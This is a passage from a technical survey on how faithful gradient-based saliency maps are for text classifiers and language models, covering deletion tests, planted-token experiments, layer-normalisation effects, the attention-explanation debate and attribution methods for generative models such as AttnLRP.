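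For the 4,154 of these posts that the network had classified correctly, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring words first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with squared gradients and slowest with random deletion. For the 809 misclassified posts, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, hoping to raise accuracy by removing evidence against the true topic. LRP did best again, because its lowest scores are negative and mark such evidence. Squared gradients are never negative, so their lowest scores mark words with hardly any effect, and deleting those helped less than deleting words at random.

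An unsigned score was very unlikely to do best on misclassified posts. The test on correctly classified posts also suits LRP better, because setting a word to zero measures its contribution, while the squared gradient measures sensitivity. Gradient times input might have done about as well as LRP, since the two give nearly the same scores in a ReLU network like this one, but the researchers did not include it.

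The main flaw of deletion tests is that the model may change its answer because the text is strange, a problem Bastings and Filippova also found in occlusion. A post with 50 blank words is unlike anything in the training data. Random deletion is only a partial control, because a method that favours verbs will break a sentence's grammar more than one that favours adjectives, and may look more faithful for that reason.

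Retraining the model on the shortened texts would make them familiar, but the retrained model may rely on different words from the original.

### Words that people highlight

Asking people which words matter avoids damaged texts, but it tests plausibility. In an example from Poerner and colleagues, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network has probably learned to treat it as a sign of that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant in one such post, but the annotator did not. A test based on the annotations would therefore count LRP's score as a mistake, even though it is probably right.

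Human annotation is also expensive. The annotated set that Poerner and colleagues used for reference has only 188 posts, all about medicine or electronics. They designed two larger tests that need no annotators.

### Stitched documents and verb agreement

For one test, Poerner and colleagues shuffled the sentences of many documents and joined them ten at a time. Each sentence stays grammatical, although the whole makes no sense. They used newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews, and trained a convolutional network and four kinds of recurrent network on each dataset. If a network assigns a joined text to the topic of space, the evidence is most likely in a sentence from a post about space, so a method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from such a sentence.

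The other test relies on grammar. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is. Poerner and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict from the words before a verb whether it would be singular or plural, and tested them on about 1.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that an LSTM of this design is right more than 99% of the time, which suggests that it uses the subject. A method scores a hit if the word it ranks as most important is the subject.

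The table gives the share of hits for gradients of the class score:

| Test and network | Random word | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, convolutional | 21% | 79% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Newsgroups, LSTM | 22% | 25% | 59% | 60% | 79% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 66% | 68% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 70% | 67% | 81% | 85% | 91% |
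| Verb agreement, LSTM | 27% | 63% | 73% | 78% | 86% |

Gradient times input matched LRP on the convolutional networks but did worse on the LSTMs. Poerner and colleagues explain that a ReLU is linear for positive inputs, which makes the gradient exact there. They had expected saturation to be the problem in the LSTM, but integrated gradients improved the newsgroup result by only one point. They suggest that 50 integration steps may have been too few.

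The gradient norm did poorly, and on newsgroups the word it ranked highest for the LSTM was hardly better than a random one. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the norm's lack of a sign. A word from a hockey post can strongly lower the score for the space class, yet the norm ranks it as high as a word that raises the score equally strongly. On verb agreement, the norm scored 63%, below the 66% from always choosing the word just before the verb.

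With two classes, gradient times input did better on all five Yelp networks when it used the gradient of the probability rather than of the class score, reaching 95% on the convolutional network. With twenty topics, the class score worked as well or better on every network. This fits the earlier argument that a map of one class score in a two-class model misses words that act through the other class's score.

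Neither test has a perfect answer key. A positive review can contain a negative sentence. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is good evidence for a plural verb, but a method that ranks it first gets no credit because it is not the subject. Poerner and colleagues accept that the percentages are unreliable on their own but argue that comparisons between methods still hold. That seems reasonable for gaps as large as 25% versus 79%.

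### Agreement in larger language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the grammar test to models that predict the next word. They trained an LSTM, a QRNN (a related recurrent network), and a 16-layer transformer. Besides verb number, they tested pronoun gender, as in "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where "she" would refer to the bride.

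In "At the polling station people vote", the word "people" makes the verb plural, while "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". To separate agreement from other influences, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's final layer with a small one that predicts only singular or plural, or masculine or feminine. They then compared the saliency scores of nouns that fit the prediction with those of nouns that conflict with it. A saliency map passes if its highest-scoring noun fits the prediction.

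All the saliency scores used the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, because the gradient's norm had done much worse in a preliminary study. One test set had sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, such as "the consultant that loves the parents". Another had passages of several hundred words in which a pronoun's gender depended on people mentioned earlier.

| Share of maps that passed | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
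|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, distracting noun | 30% | 95% | 89% |
| Transformer, distracting noun | 72% | 90% | 85% |
| LSTM, long passages | 29% | 80% | 59% |
| Transformer, long passages | 67% | 96% | 83% |

Chance is about 50%, so the plain gradient was wrong more often than right on the LSTM. SmoothGrad did very well, although the noise it adds to an embedding almost never produces the embedding of another word. Ding and Koehn suspect that vanishing gradients hurt the recurrent networks on long passages.

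They classed these results as evidence of plausibility, since a person decided which nouns ought to matter, and added two tests of faithfulness. In one, they swapped nouns without changing the grammar, for instance "nun" and "son" for "woman" and "boy", and measured how well the saliency maps from before and after the swap correlated. SmoothGrad on the LSTM passed the distracting-noun test 95% of the time, but its maps correlated at only about 0.49. The plain gradient's maps correlated at 0.53, even though they usually ranked the wrong noun first.

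Consistency alone proves little, because a program that scored words only by position would get a perfect correlation. In the other test, Ding and Koehn trained a shallower model to imitate the original and compared the two models' saliency maps. On news text, the correlation for the transformer was 0.16 with the plain gradient and 0.58 with SmoothGrad. A low correlation is ambiguous, because a model with 4 layers may compute the same answers differently from one with 16.

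One of their examples shows why a strict grammatical answer key can mislead. A small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb for a sentence whose subject was "fact", but every method gave the highest score to another singular noun, "recovery". The model may well have used "recovery" and got the verb right by luck, in which case the maps were correct even though the answer key would mark them wrong.

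### Five measures at once

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the gradient norm. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. In each of the three data sets, people had marked the words they considered important.

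They measured how well each method's scores agreed with the human highlights, how well the scores predicted the model's confidence, and how the method performed in a masking test. They used two further measures to check whether a method gave similar maps when the model's activations were similar, either for two models given the same text or for one model given two texts. On the average of all five measures, a gradient method, usually one that used the L2 norm, came first or second for every model and task.

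The average mixes plausibility with faithfulness, and it treats similar activations as evidence of similar reasoning, which is a further assumption. The masking test is easier to interpret. Atanasova and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens with mask tokens, then 20%, and so on, in order of importance, and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. A small area means that performance fell quickly. The results for BERT were:

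| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

The norm was clearly better than random order on the two tasks with short texts, but gradient times input was no better than random on any task. Atanasova and colleagues averaged gradient times input over embedding dimensions and suggest that this smooths out the differences between words. Averaging cannot be the reason, because it gives exactly the same word ranking as the dot product.

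Occlusion's poor result is also strange, because occlusion and the test both hide words, occlusion one at a time and the test many at once. The effects of single words may not add up when a tenth of the text is masked together. The norm also beat gradient times input on the convolutional network, by 35.7 to 64.5 on tweets (lower is better), whereas Poerner and colleagues had found the dot product better on that kind of network. By 2020 developers could find published support for either score, but they could not use the masking test to choose between them because its reliability was in doubt.

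### Planting tokens in the training data

Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem by constructing models that had to use certain words. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data, added them to the vocabulary, and made them determine the label of some training texts according to one of three rules:

- Under the single-token rule, a text containing "#0" has label 0, and a text containing "#1" has label 1.
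- Under the context rule, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third planted token is also present.
- Under the order rule, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

These imitate shortcuts that models learn from real data. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" means little on its own, and the order of the words matters.

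To make a synthetic example, the researchers picked a text at random, inserted the tokens at random places and set the label by the rule, regardless of what the text expressed. They added enough synthetic examples to enlarge each data set by 20%. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as synthetic.

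They used SST2, whose film-review sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Using three rules for each source, they made nine data sets, and they trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on each one.

They then checked that the models relied on the planted tokens. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the models averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, and none fell below 99.7%. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts could predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the models had also learned the real task.

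The main measure is precision at the top of the ranking. For the single-token rule, it is the share of texts in which the planted token ranks first. For the other rules, it is the average share of the two planted tokens that rank in the top two, so a method that always finds one and misses the other scores 0.5.

| Model and score | SST2: single, context, order | IMDB: single, context, order | Toxicity: single, context, order |
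|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |

The norm was nearly perfect for BERT and gradient times input was poor, while for the LSTM the order was mostly reversed. This largely explains why earlier studies disagreed. Poerner and colleagues had recommended against the norm after testing it on convolutional and recurrent networks, but their advice does not apply to BERT.

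How the gradient was reduced to one number mattered as much as the model. Taking the mean of the derivatives instead of their L2 norm reduced BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues report that another group, citing earlier work, had used the mean to look for a planted token in SST2 and found it only 12% to 13% of the time. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm, and both did equally well whether the gradient came from the class score or the probability.

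Methods that need more computation did not beat the norm on BERT. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. With 3,000 maskings per text, it matched the norm on single tokens but fell to 0.59–0.88 on the two-token rules. Integrated gradients with mask tokens as the baseline scored between 0.47 and 0.99.

Average precision doesn't show how far down the ranking a method can place the important tokens. On the toxicity data with the context rule, the LSTM's gradient norm had a precision of 0.54, but a reader would have had to go down 26 places on average to find both tokens, compared with two for BERT.

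Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, which addresses the concern that other words in a review could also support the label. The larger limits are that each result comes from one training run, and that the planted tokens are unusually clear cues in English texts with two classes. A cue spread over many ordinary words would be harder to find. The rules may also favour a measure of sensitivity, because changing "#0" to "#1" can reverse the answer.

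### Why gradient times input may fail on BERT

Bastings and colleagues guess that the gradient norm works better on BERT than on an LSTM because BERT's residual connections, which form the running sum from layer to layer, make its gradients less noisy. This would not explain why gradient times input works worse on BERT, since both scores use the same gradient.

Layer normalisation could explain it. Suppose the first thing a model does with a vector x is rescale it to a fixed length. Doubling x then has no effect on the output, and for any positive number c,

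S(cx) = S(x).

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to c must be zero. At c = 1, the chain rule gives

x · ∇S(x) = 0.

Gradient times input is therefore zero for every vector that can be rescaled without changing the output, however important the vector is. For example, if S = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) and x = (3, 4), then S is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the dot product is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The gradient norm is 0.16, which is nonzero because turning the vector would change the output.

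BERT comes close to this case. It adds three vectors for each token, a word embedding, a position vector and a segment vector that marks which passage the token belongs to, and normalises the sum. If a program multiplies the gradient by the whole sum, every score is zero apart from rounding errors and the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If it uses only the word embedding, the score need not be zero, but it must satisfy

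word · gradient = −(position + segment) · gradient.

Suppose (3, 4) is the sum of a word embedding (2, 1) and a position vector (1, 3), with no segment vector. The word scores 0.256 − 0.096 = 0.16, and the position scores 0.128 − 0.288 = −0.16. The two scores differ only in sign, so the word's score is a poor basis for a claim about the word. A standard LSTM does not normalise its embeddings, so its dot products need not cancel in this way. In models such as LLaMA, a vector's length still affects the running sum, so the argument does not apply to them directly.

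Some results from Bastings and colleagues fit this account. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero vectors had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine data sets. If the model normalises the vector, shrinking it towards zero leaves the normalised input unchanged, so the extra steps along the path add no information. With mask tokens as the baseline, the path also changes the vector's direction, and precision rose on seven of the nine data sets and stayed the same on two.

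Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived a more general form of the same result. They add up the gradient-times-input scores of all the numbers that enter a normalisation step and compare the total with that of the numbers leaving it:

total before = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) × total after.

Var is the variance of the incoming numbers, and ε is the small constant. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 1/100,000 of the total remains after the backward pass through the step.

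Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a fixed number during the backward pass. In the example, the divisor is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the gradient becomes (0.2, 0). The word then scores 0.4 and the position 0.2, which add up to the output of 0.6. Ali and colleagues also treat attention weights as fixed. The changes take a few lines of code and make the calculation slightly faster.

The scores were tested on transformers that used BERT's embeddings. Each test started from a text of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words from the most to the least important. The metric was the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as the words were restored, where a larger area is better.

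| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With the normalisation divisor fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the normalisation step, as the argument predicts. However, uncorrected gradient times input was far better than random, which could not happen if its scores were only rounding errors. This may be because Ali and colleagues used the vectors in the first layer, with positions already added. If BERT's first normalisation had also been applied by then, the dot product would not have to be zero.

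Layer normalisation is therefore a likely but unconfirmed cause of the failure on BERT. Fixing the divisor and repeating the experiment with planted tokens could test this, but neither paper does so.

### Attention weights and the gradient as a yardstick

While these tests were still producing contradictory results, other researchers were already using gradients to evaluate attention weights. Many text classifiers of the time had an LSTM followed by a single attention layer, and many papers presented these weights as explanations.

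In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights generally do not explain a model's predictions. In one test, they compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by the absolute value of gradient times input and by the effect of removing each word. For bidirectional LSTMs, the average Kendall rank correlation between the attention and gradient rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and class. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

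In another test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the model's own weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead also gave an output of 0.01. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" could not be trusted to explain the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. An IMDB review averages 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same answer. The existence of these alternatives does not show that the model's own weights are meaningless.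 Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

They also pointed out that some of the tasks did not need attention, so shuffling the weights on those tasks is weak evidence about attention in general. When they replaced the learned weights with equal ones, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 for classifying news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records.

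For a positive test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights clearly carry information about which words are useful. Like the sentence extraction test of Denil and colleagues, however, this shows that a second model can use the selected words, but not how much the LSTM's own prediction depended on them.

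Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered. An attention weight describes one intermediate step of the computation and applies to a hidden state that already mixes information from several words. A gradient covers the whole computation from the embeddings to the chosen output, and it takes one line of code and one backward pass. They found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients directly. They still thought it was worth studying what attention does inside a model, and they did not endorse any particular saliency method.

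The weakness of this test was its standard of comparison. A low correlation between two rankings shows that they differ, but not which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and word removal are insufficient for interpreting a network, but valued them because their meaning is known. Gradients and word removal agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, but they can both fail on the same input, as they do on a saturated review.

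The planted tokens later made it possible to partly check whether gradient times input was a good standard of comparison. For LSTMs, the kind of network in the debate, it was reasonable for single tokens but unreliable for combinations. On BERT, it would have been poor for both. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights, but Ali and colleagues did. On SST-2, ranking tokens by last-layer attention weights gave results much closer to those of a random order than to those of gradient times input.

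## Gradient maps for generative language models, 2019 to 2026

Explaining a generative language model's output requires a separate saliency map for each generated token, so a 300-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt requires 300 maps. The first map covers the 1,000 prompt tokens, and the last also covers the first 299 output tokens. Together the maps contain almost 345,000 scores, so users have to decide which predictions to explain and how to combine the results.

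### Maps for machine translation

Translation is a convenient test case because a reader can often tell which source word an output word should depend on. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a transformer and an older recurrent network. They explained the probability that the model assigned to each output word, given the source sentence and the translation so far. The integration path ran in 300 steps from a source sentence of zero vectors to the real one.

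The result is a matrix with one score for each pair of a source word and an output word. The table gives the scores for "It has always taken place.", which the model translated as "Elle a toujours eu lieu." Each row corresponds to one French word.

| | It | has | always | taken | place | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elle | 0.27 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| a | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
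| toujours | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| eu | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| lieu | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| . | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.54 |

"Always" accounts for most of the row total for "toujours". "Place" contributes about equally to "eu" and "lieu", which together translate "taken place". By completeness, each row adds up to the rise in the output word's probability as the source changes from zeros to the actual sentence. The total is 0.87 for "toujours" but only 0.38 for the full stop. The full stop's total may be low because the French words before it already made it likely, rather than because the model was unsure. The matrix has no columns for those words.

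To get one score per source word, He and colleagues summed each column and applied a softmax to the totals. "Always" has a total of 0.91 and a final score of 0.22, and "It" has 0.23 and 0.12. The softmax keeps the order but shrinks the differences. Summing loses more information, because "It" raises the probability of "Elle" and lowers that of "a", and these effects partly cancel.

The researchers then altered the highest-scoring words and measured the drop in BLEU, which compares a translation with one written by a person. When they altered five words per Chinese sentence, BLEU fell by over 4 points more for words chosen by integrated gradients than for random words, and by about 1 point more than for words chosen by attention. The order was the same whether they deleted the words, set them to zero or replaced them with others of the same part of speech, so the result is less likely to depend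 on the kind of change. They compared the method mainly with ones that use no gradients, so the experiment does not show whether 300 steps improve on a single gradient enough to justify the extra computation.

### Why one word and not another

A next-token prediction depends on several things at once, including grammar, topic and tone. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient times input usually gives its highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". A high score for "from" helps explain the "-ing" ending, since the word calls for a verb in that form, but not why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

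Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, differentiate the score of the predicted token t minus that of an alternative f, which they call the foil:

g*_i = ∇(z_t − z_f), score of token i = g*_i · e_i,

where the gradient is with respect to the embedding e_i. They also define a version that takes the L1 norm of g*_i. One backward pass is enough, as for an ordinary map.

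Suppose the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and gradient times input gives these scores:

| Word | Map for "are" | Map for "is" | "Are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| cabinet | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

"Cabinet" ranks first in both ordinary maps, because a verb often follows a noun. In the contrastive map, "keys" ranks first and "cabinet" counts against "are", so this map shows how each noun affects the choice of a plural verb. Subtracting one ordinary map from the other gives the contrastive map when the scores are dot products, but not when they are norms. For example, if the two gradients at a word are (3, 0) and (0, 3), both have an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0. The difference between the gradients is (3, −3), which has an L1 norm of 6.

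Yin and Neubig tested the maps on grammatical constructions in which a rule identifies the deciding word, such as "Katherine" in "Katherine can't help herself". They scored each map by the reciprocal of that word's rank, so first place scores 1 and second scores 0.5. The table gives some average scores for gradient times input on GPT-2, a 2019 model.

| Example | Distance to deciding word | Random | Ordinary | Contrastive |
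|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help *herself* | 2.94 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| A sketch of lights *doesn't* appear | 3.94 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| This goose *isn't* bothering Edward | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Phillip was lifting this *mouse* | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The ordinary map did well only when the deciding word came right before the prediction. A rule that always picked the preceding token would have done about as well on those constructions, so they are poor evidence that the map works. The contrastive map did much better than the ordinary map when the deciding word was farther away, but worse when it was adjacent. It beat the ordinary map on 7 of the 11 constructions with GPT-2 but on only 3 of 11 with GPT-Neo, a 2021 model of similar design.

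They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words, such as "is" and "are", GPT-2 had predicted, and found that the maps helped only a little. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no map, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 itself had chosen the wrong word, even the contrastive maps raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

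Making a contrastive map requires choosing a foil from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words or word pieces. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the similarity of their maps and found groups that made grammatical sense. When the target was a masculine pronoun, for instance, the feminine pronouns formed a group. A developer could therefore try one foil from each group.

Contrastive maps can also reveal the role of the model's earlier output. A French translation of "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" needs "il" for "it", because "vase" is masculine in French. The ordinary map for "il" highlighted the English word "vase", while the map for "il" against the feminine "elle" also highlighted "nouveau vase", French words the model had already written.

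### Scores for a whole answer

To explain an answer of several tokens with one map, a program can differentiate the sum of their log-probabilities:

S = Σ_j ln P(y_j | prompt, y_1, …, y_{j−1}).

*ABLE* does this for each option of a multiple-choice question. With gradient times input, the result equals the sum of the maps for the individual tokens, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

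Tokens to which the model assigned low probability contribute most to this sum and dominate the map, because gradients nearly vanish for tokens with a probability close to 1. Once the model has written "Colorado", for example, it may assign "Springs" a probability close to 1, so "Springs" adds almost nothing.

Scores can also cancel when they are added across output tokens, so a prompt word that scores 2 for one token and −2 for another gets a total of zero. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, a study of generated code, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid this by taking the absolute value of each score, normalising the scores for each output token and averaging. But this discards the signs and gives every output token equal weight, so a bracket counts as much as the name of the algorithm.

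All of these maps treat the earlier output as given. Suppose the prompt asks for an answer in French. The first word of the answer depends heavily on that instruction, but by the tenth word, the nine French words before it may be enough to keep the model in French. The instruction could then get a low score in the map for the tenth word, although without it the whole answer would have been in English. Adding up the maps recovers part of this influence from the early tokens, but still leaves out how the prompt affected later tokens by changing the words before them.

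A program that combines the scores of word pieces must also assign each space to a word. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, while ABLE, which divides each token's score among its characters, assigns the space to the word before it. The token " of" has three characters, including the space, so a third of its score goes to the preceding word. This hardly matters when comparing models over thousands of questions, but it could mislead someone reading the scores for one short sentence.

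Making a separate gradient map for each token of a 300-token answer takes 300 backward passes, while making one map for the sum of the token scores takes a single pass. Occluding each token of a 10,000-token prompt in turn takes 10,000 forward passes but little memory. Gradients need far more memory because the backward pass uses stored hidden states. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, storing one hidden state per layer for 10,000 tokens takes 2.6 gigabytes, and intermediate results within each layer add to that. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some layers and recomputing the others. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, with memory that grows with the square root of the number of layers.

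### Attention and normalisation in the backward pass

To correct gradient times input for transformers, Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as fixed numbers. But a question word may matter mainly because it directs attention to a name elsewhere in the text, and fixing the weights leaves that effect out of the word's score.

AttnLRP keeps the fixed divisor and adds rules for passing relevance through the attention weights. One rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to both the weight and the value, which adds up to twice the output, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to each.

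The other new rule concerns the softmax that turns a head's raw scores x_i into weights s_i:

R_i(before) = x_i (R_i(after) − s_i Σ_j R_j(after)).

Suppose the raw scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight receives a relevance of 1. The first raw score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets zero. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant and reaches no word. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax gives every token a positive weight even if all the raw scores are zero, so the raw scores cannot account for the whole output.

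In practice, the whole calculation takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient, and the software library LXT provides it for LLaMA and other models.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2-7B by replacing tokens from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so higher is better. They also asked Mixtral 8x7B questions about paragraphs and counted how often the top-scoring token was part of the answer.

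| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

The Mixtral column measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a model can use words outside the answer. The other two columns come closer to testing faithfulness, although replacing tokens produces strange texts. Gradient times input did little better than random on both. SmoothGrad, which had done very well in Ding and Koehn's grammar tests on smaller models, did worse than random on Wikipedia.

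Normalisation probably caused the trouble with gradient times input on BERT, and it may also explain the method's poor result here, although in LLaMA an embedding's length still affects the running sum. The gradient norm does not have this weakness, but Achtibat and colleagues did not include it.

Researchers are still revising the rules for AttnLRP. LRP is supposed to conserve relevance, meaning that the relevance scores in each layer add up to the output score (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions for transformers ignore positional encoding and lose the relevance that belongs to it.

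### Comparisons with random words

A score such as 2.50 is hard to interpret without knowing what random words would achieve on the same text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test around that comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept words) − s(no words)) / (s(full text) − s(no words)),

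where s is the model's score for its original prediction. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is what chance would give.

In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", against 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting everything else gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. With the same explanation, filling the gaps with words from other reviews, which they call retrieval infill, gives a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

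They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, with 500 texts for each. These are some of the win rates:

| Model, task and scores | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base, sentence pairs, gradient | 97.2% | 90.1% |
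| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The choice between deletion and infill can decide whether an explanation passes, as the first row shows, but it usually doesn't. On short texts the median gap between the two methods was 1.7 points, and for attention, 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task crossed the researchers' 55% threshold when the removal method changed. Results that hold under both methods, such as the gradient results for sentence pairs in the table, deserve more trust.

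Under deletion, the gradient had a win rate below 50%, worse than keeping words at random, in 14 of its 28 English combinations, compared with 4 of 28 for attention. On short film-review sentences, it fell below 50% for five of the seven models. It did much better on full-length reviews, with win rates of 91.4% for Qwen 2.5 and 78.4% for Mistral.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Attention's win rate in these languages ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across both removal methods. Part of this spread comes from the texts rather than the languages. For GPT-2 in German, attention's win rate was 52.4% on reviews written in German but 34.1% on reviews translated from English.

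People had also marked the important words in the sentence pairs, but the maps' agreement with their choices was almost uncorrelated with the win rate. This is further evidence that plausible maps are not necessarily faithful.

### The first and latest tokens

Activation magnitude can be very large on the first token, regardless of which token it is. Gradient scores also depend on position, but they tend to be high at both ends of a text. Yin and Neubig found that the most recent token usually scores highest when the model predicts the next one. Basu and Chakraborty found that where gradients did worse than a random choice of words, they typically gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a" in the example above.

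Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, found both peaks, at the start and the end, in one experiment. They had language models write out solutions to mathematics problems, scored each token of the reasoning by its effect on the final answer, and averaged the scores by position. The scores were highest in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. Pala and colleagues explain that every later token can attend to the first tokens, while the last tokens come just before the answer.

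The peak at the start is probably not the attention sink seen with activations, because the reasoning comes after the prompt and its first words are not the first tokens the model reads. Some of the high scores at both ends may also reflect real importance, since a solution often starts by restating the problem and ends by stating the result. One could separate the effects of position and content by moving the same sentence to different places in a text and comparing its scores. Until someone has done this for a given model, a high score on an opening "a" or on the latest token is weak evidence that the word matters.

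### Second derivatives

A map built from first derivatives misses words in flat regions. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose adding second derivatives, which measure curvature. The score for token i is

M_i × (β × curvature_i + γ × masking_i).

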